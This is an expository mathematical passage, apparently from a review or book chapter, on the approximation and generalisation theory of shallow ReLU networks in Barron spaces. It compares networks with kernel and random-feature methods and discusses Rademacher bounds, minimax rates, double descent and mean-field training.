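The first part of this conclusion is hard to dispute. Entropy limits every method, so an exponent near 1/2 in 100 dimensions is possible only if the class is small enough. The second part doesn't follow, because two classes of the same size can contain very different functions. The functions with 51.5 derivatives are all very smooth, whereas the Barron space also contains single neurons, which have creases. Polynomials and networks with fixed inner weights reach the rate on the smooth functions, but on the whole Barron ball no method that fixes its building blocks in advance has an exponent above 3/(2d), which is 0.015 for 100 inputs. Low metric entropy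 means only that a good list of functions exists, and on the Barron ball it is shallow networks that come within a logarithmic factor of the best list.

### Smoothness of another kind

Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, looks for a kind of smoothness that would explain the rate. If errors typically fall like m^(-s/d) for functions with s units of smoothness, then the rate m^(-1/2) corresponds to d/2 units. Functions in Barron's original Fourier class can have far fewer than d/2 ordinary derivatives, and Schavemaker gives an example. He accepts that the class escapes the curse in terms of classical smoothness, but asks whether that is the right notion of smoothness for shallow networks.

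As an alternative, Schavemaker defines new spaces called ADZ spaces. Schavemaker defines their norms by splitting a function into spherical harmonics, which play the role of sines and cosines on the sphere of directions, and measuring smoothness with differential operators. These operators are defined using the Mellin transform, a version of the Fourier transform for functions of a positive variable such as the distance from the origin. Schavemaker's main result is that for every whole number α ≥ 1, the functions with a finite Fourier integral of order α belong to the ADZ space of order α. That space lies inside a space much like that of infinitely wide networks with activation ReLU^(α−1), where α = 1 means the step function. A function's norm never increases from one of these spaces to the next larger one.

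Functions in Barron's class have a regularity that ordinary derivatives don't measure, and it is enough to represent them by neurons. Mao and Xu's count agrees with the estimate of d/2 units. Up to logarithms, the entropy exponent of Barron's class is 1/2 + 1/d, the same as for a Sobolev class with d/2 + 1 derivatives. Whether the class "defies" the curse depends partly on what "defies" means. DeVore and colleagues mean that a good rate is possible without many classical derivatives. Schavemaker's theorem doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the functions still have to be regular in another sense.

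### Constants and norms that grow with the dimension

The exponent describes how fast the error shrinks as m grows with d fixed, but not how large the constant factor is. For plain sampling this factor is known, since the error is at most ‖f‖_B/√m. For the sharper rate, Siegel and Xu did not track how the constant depends on d. They warn that it may be large and describe their results as mainly interesting for "problems in fixed moderate dimension".

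With 100 inputs, the sharper rate is of little practical use. Dividing every direction of the sphere of inner weights into two parts gives 2^100 cells, or about 10^30, so no realistic network has enough neurons to make the cells small. The sharper rate improves on m^(-1/2) by a factor of m^0.015, which is 1.23 for a million neurons and reaches 10 only when m is about 10^67. A constant that grows even moderately with d would cancel this gain.

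The norm of the target can also grow with the dimension d. For |x| on the unit ball it grows only like √d, but for a bump that equals 1 on the ball of radius 1/2 and vanishes outside the unit ball, it grows exponentially. The number of neurons that sampling requires depends on the square of the norm, so for such bumps it grows exponentially too. They therefore suffer from the curse of dimensionality, even though the exponent in the rate is still 1/2.

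## Comparison with kernels and random features

On the Barron ball, networks have an advantage over random feature models and kernel methods because their inner weights can depend on the target. The other methods, which are older and much easier to compute with, fix the inner weights in advance and fit only the outer ones. They do as well as networks on some targets, but on others, including single neurons, the number of parameters they need grows exponentially with the dimension.

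### Freezing the inner weights

A random feature model is a shallow network whose inner weights we draw once from a distribution π and then freeze. Its m neurons are fixed functions of x, so the output is linear in the outer weights. The least-squares loss therefore has no bad local minima, and we can minimize it by solving a system of linear equations.

A kernel method uses infinitely many frozen neurons at once. If we penalise the squares of the outer weights and let m grow, the fitted function depends on the neurons only through the kernel

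k_π(x, x′) = E_π[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)],

the average product of a neuron's outputs at x and x′. The fit has the form c_1k_π(x_1, x) + … + c_nk_π(x_n, x), with one term per data point, and the n coefficients again solve a linear system. When (w, b) is uniform on the Euclidean unit sphere, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* gives the kernel in closed form:

k(x, x′) = |z||z′| (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ) / (2π(d + 1)).

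Here z = (x, 1), z′ = (x′, 1), φ is the angle between them, and π is the usual mathematical constant. We can therefore evaluate the kernel of an infinitely wide frozen network by computing one angle.

Every kernel has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. In this space, the value of a function f at x equals the inner product of f with k(x, ·). For k_π, it is the space H_π of all functions

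f(x) = ∫ a(w, b) σ(w·x + b) dπ(w, b) with E_π[a²] finite,

and ‖f‖_π is the square root of the smallest such E_π[a²]. To check this, note that k_π(x, ·) is the network with outer weights σ(w·x + b). Its inner product with f is the average product of the two networks' outer weights, E_π[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)], which is f(x).

### The Barron space as a union

E and colleagues prove that the Barron space is the union of the spaces H_π over all distributions π on the sphere |w| + |b| = 1. The proof needs two inclusions:

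1. Let f be in H_π. The average of |a| is never more than its root mean square, so f has a representation of total variation at most ‖f‖_π. Hence f is a Barron function and ‖f‖_B ≤ ‖f‖_π.
2. Let f be a nonzero Barron function, and let μ be a signed measure that represents it with total variation ‖f‖_B. Take π = |μ|/‖f‖_B as the distribution of inner weights, and give every neuron the outer weight ‖f‖_B or −‖f‖_B. Then E_π[a²] = ‖f‖_B², so f is in H_π and ‖f‖_π ≤ ‖f‖_B.

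Together, the two steps show that ‖f‖_B is the smallest of the norms ‖f‖_π. Each Barron function f therefore has a kernel, defined by some π, for which ‖f‖_π = ‖f‖_B, but finding that kernel requires knowing f. A kernel method fixes π beforehand, while a shallow network can adjust π during training, which is why E and colleagues describe the network as an adaptive kernel method.

With one input, we can compare the two norms directly. Let f be a function on [0, 1] with f(0) = f′(0) = 0, and freeze neurons whose creases t are uniform on [0, 1]. The neuron σ(x − t) has size 1 + t, so after rescaling its outer weight is f″(t)(1 + t). The norms are

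‖f‖_B = ∫ |f″(t)| (1 + t) dt and ‖f‖_π = (∫ f″(t)² (1 + t)² dt)^(1/2).

For x², the Barron norm is 3 and the kernel norm is 3.06, so freezing the creases barely increases the norm. If the slope of f instead rises steadily from 0 to 1 over an interval of width δ around 0.5, the Barron norm is 1.5 for every δ, but the kernel norm is about 1.5/√δ, which is 15 for δ = 0.01 and 150 for δ = 0.0001. As δ goes to zero, f approaches the neuron σ(x − 0.5), whose kernel norm is infinite.

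### F_1 and F_2

Bach studies the same contrast in any dimension with two spaces, F_1 and F_2. For ReLU, F_1 is the Barron space in its signed-measure form. F_2 is the RKHS for a fixed distribution of inner weights, here uniform on the Euclidean sphere. F_2 lies inside F_1 by the first step above.

A single neuron has norm at most 1 in F_1, because a point mass has total variation 1. It belongs to F_2 only if it is affine on the domain. The argument behind the structure theorem shows that a function has a continuous gradient if its measure assigns no mass to any great sphere. Every great sphere has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so all functions in F_2 have continuous gradients, and the only finite networks among them are affine.

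Even affine functions have larger norms in F_2 than in F_1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the inner product that gives f(x), shows that |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x, x). On the unit ball k(x, x) is at most 1/(d + 1), so any function that reaches 1 there has an F_2 norm of at least √(d + 1). With 100 inputs, the function x_1 therefore has an F_2 norm of at least 10. Its F_1 norm is at most 2, because x_1 = σ(x_1) − σ(−x_1).

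The difference is larger for functions that depend on a single direction, f(x) = φ(w·x). Bach shows that their F_1 norm is no larger than that of the one-variable function φ, whatever the dimension. But to guarantee that f is in F_2, φ needs about d/2 derivatives, as many as a function of all d inputs needs. This is because a network can place all its neurons along w, while in a kernel method they are fixed in advance and spread over all directions.

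E and colleagues measured the effect by learning a single neuron from examples, once with a network and once with kernel ridge regression, the standard kernel method, using uniform inner weights. They assumed that the mean squared test error falls like n^(-β) and estimated β.

| Inputs d | β, network | β, kernel | Factor in data for a tenfold smaller error, network | Same factor, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
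| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 7 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 9.6 | about 14 million |

The target could hardly favour the network more, since one neuron represents it exactly.

### Kolmogorov widths

A better distribution π, or building blocks other than neurons, might help the frozen method. Kolmogorov widths settle how much. If we fix N functions and fit only their coefficients, we search a linear space of dimension N. The N-th Kolmogorov width of a set of functions is the worst error left when we approximate the set from the best linear space of dimension N:

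d_N = inf over V of sup over f of the distance from f to V,

where V runs over all N-dimensional linear spaces and f over the set. A lower bound on the width applies to polynomials, waves and random features alike. It also applies to kernel methods, with N = n, because the functions k(x_i, ·) depend on the inputs x_i but not on the labels.

In the unit ball of the Barron space, the hardest function to approximate from a linear space V is always a single neuron, which is also the simplest function for a network to represent. Suppose V approximates every neuron of size 1 to within ε. A function in the ball is a weighted average of such neurons and their negatives, or a limit of such averages. The same average of the approximations lies in V and is within ε of the function.

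Barron proved the first lower bound in 1993, for the functions with C_f ≤ 1. As E and Wojtowytsch restate it, the worst error is at least (c/d)N^(-1/d), where c is the same constant in every dimension. The proof uses 2N orthogonal functions from the class, each with L2 norm at least r:

1. Rescale the functions to length 1 and project them onto V. Each of the N vectors in an orthonormal basis of V contributes at most 1 to the sum of the squared lengths of the projections. The sum is therefore at most N.
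2. There are 2N functions, so at least one projection has squared length at most 1/2.
3. Before rescaling, that function was at a distance of at least r/√2 from V.

Barron used waves with frequencies up to order N^(1/d), scaled down so that C_f ≤ 1, which makes r of order N^(-1/d).

Siegel and Xu replace the waves with the oscillating functions on thin strips from their entropy bound, which are only nearly orthogonal, and prove that the width of the ReLU^k ball is at least of order

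N^(-(2k + 1)/(2d)).

This is the order of the L2 norm of each strip function.

In the other direction, Siegel and Xu show that the fixed neurons from their approximation theorem already achieve this order, because the remainders are no larger than this order. Networks gain an extra 1/2 in the exponent by sampling those remainders, which requires inner weights that depend on the target.

The table gives the exponents for ReLU and the factor by which the number of fixed functions or neurons must grow to reduce the error tenfold, ignoring constants.

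| Inputs d | Exponent, fixed functions | Exponent, network | Factor, fixed functions | Factor, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 4.6 million | 35 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.515 | about 5 × 10^66 | 87 |

A neuron has d + 2 parameters, while a fixed function has one, its coefficient. Barron allowed for this by comparing the two methods at equal numbers of parameters, as Kůrková and Sanguineti (2002) describe in *Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation*. With 100 inputs, counting parameters instead of neurons multiplies the network's count by 102 but leaves the factor of 87 unchanged.

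The width bound implies that a kernel method needs at least on the order of ε^(-2d/3) data points to reach an L2 error of ε, even without noise in the labels. *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks* (Liu, Dadi and Cevher, 2024) cites a requirement of order ε^(-d) for a single ReLU neuron. The width bound gives a smaller exponent, but both requirements are exponential in d.

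### What the constants hide

The factor of 5 × 10^66 applies in the limit of small errors, but a linear method can do far better at moderate accuracy. Suppose the 100 inputs are independent standard normal variables and we want to approximate every neuron σ(w·x) with |w| = 1. Expanding ReLU in Hermite polynomials gives the error left after fitting polynomials in all the inputs.

| Fixed functions | Number N | L2 error, relative to the neuron's L2 norm |
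|---|---|---|
| Constant and coordinates | 101 | 43% |
| Polynomials up to degree 2 | 5,151 | 15% |
| Polynomials up to degree 4 | 4.6 million | 9.6% |
| Polynomials up to degree 6 | 1.7 billion | 7.3% |

The first few thousand functions remove most of the error, and adding more reduces it very little. If an error of 15 per cent is acceptable, a linear method is practical here. This is consistent with Barron's bound, which starts at c/d instead of at a fixed level.

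### How large the kernel norm has to be

Widths limit the number of functions but not the size of their coefficients. E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning*, limit the norm instead, so they can analyze infinitely many frozen neurons. They ask how closely functions with an RKHS norm of at most t can approximate the function of Barron norm 1 that is hardest to approximate.

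Their argument compares both sets of functions with a third, the space V spanned by the first N eigenfunctions of the kernel. Leaving out constants, every function with RKHS norm t lies within tN^(-α) of V, while some function in the Barron ball is at least N^(-β) away from it. The distance between the two functions is then at least N^(-β) − tN^(-α). If N is chosen so that the second term is half the first, t is of order N^(α−β), and the remaining distance is of order

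t^(-β/(α−β)).

For several common random feature kernels and some neural tangent kernels (which describe networks whose weights barely move in training), they take α = 1/4 − 3/(4d) and β = 1/d, which gives the exponent 4/(d − 7). They also print 4/(d − 10), which does not follow from these values. With 100 inputs, 4/(d − 7) is 0.043, so for a tenfold smaller error the RKHS norm has to grow by a factor of about 10^23. For uniform inner weights, the sharp rates α = 1/2 + 3/(2d) and β = 3/(2d) give the exponent 3/d, and the factor rises to about 10^33.

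So far, the worst function may depend on t. E and Wojtowytsch also construct a single Barron function that kernels approximate this poorly for a sequence of norms t tending to infinity. They leave open whether some function is approximated this poorly at every large t.

### Targets that suit a kernel

All these lower bounds concern the worst function in the Barron ball, and a particular target may be much easier. Bach proves that a function belongs to F_2 if its derivatives up to order about d/2 + 3/2 are bounded. On such smooth functions, frozen neurons reach the same rate as networks do on the Barron ball. When the target lies in the RKHS, E and colleagues' bounds on the test error of the two methods fall at the same rate in n, up to logarithms, and differ mainly in the norm that multiplies that rate. For x², the two norms were 3 and 3.06.

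The exponents also assume that the inputs are spread over all d dimensions. If the data lie in a five-dimensional subspace, every neuron acts on them as a neuron with five inputs. The exponent for linear methods is then 0.3 even if d is 100, which is still below the network's 0.8.

Kernels also keep their computational advantage. Greedy algorithms have to search for the best neuron at every step, and Bach notes that this search is NP-hard for ReLU.

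## How the norm bounds generalisation error

So far we have asked how closely a network can approximate a known target function. In learning, we only see labels for n random inputs and choose a network that fits them. The Barron norm also bounds the number of examples needed to learn the target this way.

### Three sources of error

Let f* be the target, so that each label equals f*(x), possibly plus noise, and consider all networks with m neurons and path norm at most Q. Even the best of these networks differs from f* by some amount, called the approximation error, which the direct theorem bounds. The network with the lowest loss on the n training points is usually a different one, because the training loss only estimates the expected loss on new inputs. This adds the estimation error. The training algorithm may also stop before it reaches the lowest training loss, which adds the optimisation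 error. The theorems below assume that training finds the minimum, so they leave out the optimisation error.

If we fix a network before seeing the data, its training loss is close to its expected loss by the law of large numbers. But we choose the fitted network because its training loss is low, and that loss may be low by chance. This is more likely when we choose from a more varied set of networks. We therefore need a bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss that holds for all networks in the set at once.

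### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how varied a set of functions is on the data. Give each input x_i a random sign ξ_i, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the function in the set F that matches these signs best:

Rad_n(F) = (1/n) E[sup over f in F of ξ_1f(x_1) + … + ξ_nf(x_n)].

The Rademacher complexity of a single function is 0, because the random signs average out. For the set of all functions with values between −1 and 1, it is 1 if the inputs are distinct, because some function in the set matches any given choice of signs. Such a set can fit pure noise perfectly, so a low training loss is no evidence of a low error on new data.

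The connection with the gap comes from comparing the training sample with a second, imaginary sample. Swapping x_i with its counterpart in the second sample reverses the sign of the difference f(x_i) − f(x_i′) but doesn't change any probabilities, so we may as well swap at random. A standard theorem then says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F with |f| ≤ B has a training average within

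2 E[Rad_n(F)] + B√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

of its true average.

For the Barron ball of radius Q on the unit cube, E and colleagues prove that

Rad_n ≤ 2Q √(2 ln(2d)/n).

To keep the proof short, we write x̃ = (x, 1) and w̃ = (w, b), so that a neuron is aσ(w̃·x̃), and we measure w̃ by its l1 norm.

1. *Reduce to a single neuron.* Represent f by neurons with |w̃| = 1 and total variation at most Q. The sum of ξ_i f(x_i) is then a weighted total of the same sum for single neurons, so it is at most Q times the largest value of |Σ ξ_i σ(w̃·x̃_i)| over all w̃ with |w̃| ≤ 1.
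2. *Remove the absolute value.* The choice w̃ = 0 gives zero, so the largest value of the sum and the largest value of its negative are both at least zero. The largest absolute value is at most their total. Both have the same expected value, because reversing all the signs turns one into the other. This gives the factor 2.
3. *Remove the ReLU.* Fix all signs except ξ_1 and average over ξ_1 = 1 and ξ_1 = −1. The result is half the largest value, over pairs of weights w̃ and ṽ, of an expression that contains x̃_1 only through σ(w̃·x̃_1) − σ(ṽ·x̃_1). Since ReLU never changes by more than its input, this difference is at most |w̃·x̃_1 − ṽ·x̃_1|. We can drop the absolute value because exchanging w̃ and ṽ leaves the rest of the expression unchanged. So replacing σ(w̃·x̃_1) by w̃·x̃_1 cannot lower the expected maximum. Do the same for the other data points. This step is called contraction.
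4. *Take the maximum over coordinates.* What remains is w̃·v, where v = Σ ξ_i x̃_i. For |w̃| ≤ 1 its largest value is the largest |v_j|. Each v_j is a sum of n random signs multiplied by numbers of size at most 1, so E[exp(λv_j)] ≤ exp(λ²n/2) for every λ > 0. The exponential of λ times a maximum is at most the sum of all the exponentials, and there are 2d of them, one for each v_j and −v_j. Taking logarithms shows that the expected maximum is at most ln(2d)/λ + λn/2, which equals √(2n ln(2d)) for the best λ. Multiplying by 2Q/n gives the theorem.

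(The constant input adds a coordinate, so d should strictly be d + 1, but this hardly changes the number.)

For Q = 10, d = 100 and a million data points, the bound is about 0.065, while a function in this ball can take values as large as 10. The bound doesn't depend on the number of neurons, even if there are infinitely many, because step 1 replaces the whole network with its best single neuron. The dimension appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 inputs to 10,000 raises the bound by 37 per cent.

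### A guarantee before training

This bound requires a limit Q on the path norm, but in practice we don't know the right limit. E and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss, and minimise

training loss + λ(path norm + 1), with λ at least λ_n = 4√(2 ln(2d)/n).

The loss is half the squared error, and the target and the network's output lie between 0 and 1. Up to constant factors, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the minimiser f̂ satisfies

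E|f̂(x) − f*(x)|² ≤ ‖f*‖²/m + λ‖f*‖ + (‖f*‖ + √(ln(n/δ)))/√n,

where ‖f*‖ is the Barron norm of the target, or 1 if the norm is smaller than that in the last two terms.

The first term depends on the width and the other two on the data. The proof compares f̂ with the network f_m from the direct theorem, which only has to exist. This network has a squared error of at most 3‖f*‖²/m and a path norm of at most 2‖f*‖, so its penalised loss is small. The penalised loss of f̂ is no larger, because f̂ minimises it. Since λ ≥ λ_n, the penalty is at least as large as the main part of the Rademacher bound on the gap between training and expected loss. So the penalised loss of f̂ is, up to small terms, an upper bound on its expected loss.

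For ‖f*‖ = 10, d = 100 and a million data points, as before, λ_n is 0.013 and the second term is 0.13. The width term is 0.1 for 1,000 neurons and falls as the network grows. The guarantee is modest, since always predicting 1/2 already has a squared error of at most 0.25. A hundred times as much data lowers the second term to 0.013.

E and colleagues contrast their result with an older bound for sigmoidal networks, of order 1/m + md ln(n)/n. Its second term grows with the number of parameters. In the example, that term passes 1 at about 720 neurons, and beyond that the bound is useless for outputs between 0 and 1. The new bound still holds when the network has many more neurons than data points. Noise with Gaussian-like tails adds only logarithmic factors. For classification into two classes, the excess error rate over the best possible classifier falls more slowly, like n^(-1/4).

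### Bounds computed after training

Most earlier bounds contain norms of the trained network instead of the target. E and colleagues call these a posteriori estimates and call bounds that depend only on the target a priori estimates, borrowing both terms from numerical analysis. An a posteriori estimate needs no assumption about the target, but we can evaluate it only after training, and it may be enormous. E and colleagues cite calculations for real shallow networks in which the best such bounds were of order 100,000.

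Their experiments show how much the penalty changes this. They trained shallow ReLU networks with 10,000 neurons to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 (MNIST) and to separate two classes of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each run took 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser, and the table gives averages over five runs. The penalty was λ = 0.1λ_n, a tenth of what the theorem requires.

| Data | n | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Path norm / √n |
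|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | no | 100% | 70.5% | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 100 | no | 100% | 78.7% | 162 |
| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 |

The penalty reduces the path norm by a factor of 200 to 1,200 but raises or lowers the test accuracy by less than four percentage points. Without the penalty, the path norm grows as the network gets wider, but with it the norm stays almost constant. The penalised networks were also much more stable when E and colleagues varied the scale of the random initial weights, and clearly more accurate when those weights were large.

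The last column leaves out the factor 4√(2 ln(2d)), which is about 17 for CIFAR-10 images because each has 3,072 inputs. For the penalised network trained on 10,000 images, whose path norm is 14, the full bound on the gap is about 2.5. The loss can't exceed 0.5, so even this bound guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.05 with the same path norm would take about 25 million images. The penalty makes the bound far smaller and keeps it from growing with the width, but at these sample sizes the bound is still too large to explain the observed accuracy.

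### The best possible rate

The a priori estimate gives a mean squared error of order n^(-1/2), up to logarithms. Statisticians compare such rates with the minimax rate, which is the worst error over all targets in a class for the best possible method. For the unit ball of the Barron space and labels with Gaussian noise, the minimax rate of the mean squared error is

n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)).

The exponent follows from the metric entropy of the ball. It takes about 1/ε² examples with noisy labels to distinguish two functions at distance ε from each other, so each example provides about ε² bits. Specifying a function in the ball to within ε takes about ε^(-2d/(d+3)) bits. With n examples, we therefore need nε² to be about ε^(-2d/(d+3)), and solving for ε² gives the rate.

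Parhi and Nowak proved the lower bound, that no method achieves a faster rate, for a slightly different class of functions. Yang and Zhou (2023), in *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, cite this proof, whose argument carries over. The lower bound also follows from combining Siegel and Xu's entropy estimate with a general theorem of Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron. For the upper bound, Yang and Zhou show that least squares over shallow ReLU networks reaches the rate up to a factor of (log n)⁴. They choose the number of neurons, m, to balance two errors. The squared approximation error is of order m^(-(d+3)/d) and the estimation error is of order m/n, up to logarithms, so the best m is of order n^(d/(2d+3)). With ten inputs and a million examples, that is about 400 neurons, ignoring constants.

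For networks with more parameters than examples, the same paper only reached n^(-1/2), because it used the ordinary Rademacher complexity. That quantity considers every function in the ball, including functions far from the target that no sensible fit would return. The sequel, *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023), considers only functions whose root-mean-square size on the data is at most δ. For a ball of radius M, this local Rademacher complexity is at most of order

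δ^(3/(d+3)) M^(d/(d+3)) / √n,

up to a logarithm and whatever the width. The smaller δ is, the harder it is to match random signs. The estimation error settles where the local complexity equals δ², and for fixed M this gives δ² = n^(-(d+3)/(2d+3)), the minimax rate.

Yang and Zhou prove this both for networks with a fixed limit on the path norm and for networks trained with a path-norm penalty or, equivalently, weight decay. The width must be at least of order n^(d/(2d+3)) but has no upper limit. They assume bounded labels and clip the network's output to the same bound. The constants depend on d, but they don't work out how.

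Liu and colleagues accept a slightly worse exponent to control this dependence. They prove the rate n^(-(d+2)/(2d+2)) for wide networks with a path-norm penalty, and the constant in their entropy bound grows at most linearly with d. They also allow unbounded labels if very large values are rare enough, which covers Gaussian noise. They note that it is still unclear how the constant in the minimax rate depends on d.

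The table shows how much more data a tenfold smaller mean squared error takes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Inputs d | Rate n^(-1/2) | Liu and colleagues | Minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 22 | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 32 |
| 10 | 100 | 68 | 59 |
| 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 |

In high dimensions, the refinements improve the bound very little. With 100 input dimensions and a million examples, the minimax rate is better than n^(-1/2) by a factor of 1.1, which is smaller than the logarithmic factors in the proofs.

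### Double descent under a path-norm penalty

In many experiments, the test error falls as the network grows, rises until the number of parameters is close to the number of examples, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The usual explanation for the peak is overfitting, since a network that can only just fit the data has to represent an irregular function to fit the noise as well.

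Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that networks of any depth trained with a path-norm penalty can show the same curve because of the penalty. A large penalty shrinks the network towards zero and away from the target, so the error rises and falls with the penalty. The guarantee that Yu uses requires a penalty that grows with the width up to a certain point, beyond which a smaller penalty is enough. For a shallow network, this point, and so the peak in the error, lies roughly where dm ln n equals n, or at about 720 neurons in the example with 100 inputs and a million data points.

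For a shallow ReLU network without biases and inputs of length at most 1, a short calculation shows that a large penalty forces a large error. Let g be the fitted network, let P be its path norm, and suppose that the data loss is half the mean squared error. Multiplying all outer weights by a factor slightly above or below 1 cannot lower the penalised loss, so the derivative in this factor is zero. Hence λP equals the average of (y_i − g(x_i))g(x_i) over the data. Since |g| ≤ P, this average is at most P times the root mean square of y_i − g(x_i), which is in turn at most the error of g on the training inputs plus the size of the noise. If g is not zero, dividing by P shows that the error is at least λ minus the size of the noise. If g is zero, the error is the size of the target. Yu proves such a lower bound for every local minimum and combines it with upper bounds to show that, for a suitable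 ratio of target norm to noise, the error at the peak divided by the error of very wide networks grows without limit as n increases.

The peak therefore depends on how one sets the penalty. Yu shows that no single penalty for all widths can both satisfy the requirement near the peak and reach the low error of very wide networks. But the bound for wide networks, with its smaller penalty, holds at every width and has no peak. Using that penalty throughout loses only the sharper guarantee for narrow networks. Yu doesn't claim that shrinkage explains double descent in networks trained without a penalty, where the peak was first observed.

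The curve also depends on the quantity on the horizontal axis. *The φ Curve* (2025) plots the test loss of shallow networks trained on noisy data against several norms of the trained weights instead of the width. Double descent remains when the norm is the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared weights) or spectral complexity (a product of matrix norms). Of the measures compared, the path norm was the most suitable for a network's capacity.

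### When the target has a large norm

All these guarantees are useful only if ‖f*‖ is much smaller than √n. If the target is a bump whose norm grows exponentially with d, the number of examples needed for a useful bound also grows exponentially. We usually can't check whether ‖f*‖ is small enough, because we don't know f*.

The method still works for targets outside the Barron space, but at a slower rate. Yang and Zhou let the limit on the path norm grow with n and show that, for functions with α bounded derivatives, wide networks then reach the minimax rate n^(-2α/(d+2α)), the best that any method can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds for every α below (d + 3)/2. For fixed α, the rate slows as d grows, so these targets are subject to the curse of dimensionality. For functions of ten variables with bounded slope, the rate is n^(-1/6) and the limit on the path norm grows like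 n^(11/24). Reducing the error tenfold then takes a million times as much data.

Experiments can also give indirect evidence about the norm. The penalised MNIST network trained on 60,000 digits has a path norm of about 66 and labels 97.8 per cent of the test digits correctly. So a function of norm at most about 66 can classify most of the digits correctly, even if the exact target has a much larger norm.

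Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ ∑_{i=1}^d x_i^2*, tested the theory on a target whose norm can be calculated. On [−1, 1], the function x² has Barron norm 6, with each half of the interval contributing 3. The average of x_1², …, x_d² therefore has norm at most 6 in every dimension. The sum is d times larger than the average, so to learn the sum to a fixed accuracy, they needed the squared error of the average to shrink like 1/d². Setting 6√(ln d/n) equal to ε/d² gives n of order d⁴, up to logarithms, for fixed ε.

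With a penalty on the weights, the number of examples needed grew more slowly than this, as d² according to the paper's abstract and d^2.5 according to its introduction. The a priori estimate covers the worst target of a given norm, so it is unsurprising that a particular target is easier. A network designed for the task needed far fewer examples still. It applies the same small network to each coordinate and adds up the results, a structure that the Barron norm doesn't take into account.

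### When nothing limits the norm of the fit

The guarantees also require the fitted network to have a small path norm. Many practitioners train without an explicit penalty and rely on the training procedure to favour good solutions, which is called implicit regularisation. E and colleagues call this gap "the most unsatisfactory aspect" of their result.

Their table supports the objection. The CIFAR-10 network trained on 10,000 images without a penalty has a path norm of about 5,800, yet it classifies 84.5 per cent of the test images correctly. Given enough data, a small path norm is therefore sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The theory can't explain why the unpenalised network does well.

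E and colleagues reply that one can add the penalty. In their view, the penalised problem is robust, while without the penalty, success depends on tuning the optimiser and initial weights carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that the penalty clearly helped on the sum of squares. When they instead stopped training at the lowest validation error, the number of examples needed grew like d^4.5, where d is the number of inputs. This is faster than the d⁴ guaranteed by the theory with a penalty. Doubling the number of inputs then takes about 23 times as many examples, compared with four to six times with a penalty. The penalised networks also had nearly sparse weight matrices, as expected from the target's structure, while early stopping left them dense. On the image data, the penalty made little difference to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues needed high accuracy on a smooth function without noise,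 which is typical of scientific computing, whereas a classifier only has to put each image on the right side of a threshold.

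## Whether training finds the networks the theory promises

The direct theorem proves that good networks exist, but in practice the weights come from gradient descent, which can get stuck because the training loss isn't convex in the weights. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, cite an example with Gaussian inputs in which the loss has bad local minima even though a shallow ReLU network produced the labels. More is known about very wide networks.

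### Neurons as particles

Write the network as an average of m neurons, and let the loss R be half the mean squared error. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent moves a neuron (a, w, b) with velocity −∇V, where

V(a, w, b) = E[(f(x) − f*(x)) a σ(w·x + b)].

(The gradient also has a factor of 1/m, which we remove by speeding up time.) V is the average product of the network's current error and the neuron's output, so each neuron moves in the direction that best cancels the error.

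The other neurons affect V only through the network's output f. Each neuron is like a particle in a force field that all the particles create together, and the parameter distribution π determines this field. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, prove for differentiable neurons that as m grows, the motion of the particles converges to a flow of π:

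∂π/∂t = div(π∇V).

In this equation, called the mean-field limit, mass moves with velocity −∇V, and none appears or disappears. It is also called a Wasserstein gradient flow because it is the steepest descent of R with respect to the Wasserstein distance W_2. This distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance that mass must travel to turn one into the other.

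The loss is convex in π because f depends linearly on π. If we could remove mass from one place and add it in another, we could always improve a network that isn't optimal. But gradient descent has to move mass continuously and cannot "teleport" it, as E and Wojtowytsch write. For example, suppose the inputs lie in [0, 1] and every neuron has negative w and b. Then every neuron outputs zero on the data and ∇V is zero at each of them, so none of them move, however large the error is.

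### The scale of the initial weights

Dividing the sum of the neurons by √m instead of m leaves the set of functions unchanged but makes training very different. Take 10,000 neurons with random signs and sizes of about 1.

| Factor in front of the sum | Initial output | Initial path norm | Movement per neuron that changes the output by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | about 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
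| 1/√m | about 1 | about 100 | about 0.01 |

When the sum over neurons is scaled by 1/√m, small movements of many neurons add up to a large change in the output. The inner weights therefore barely change, and the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, which is a kernel method. Chizat and Bach call this lazy training. Larger initial weights in an ordinary sum have the same effect.

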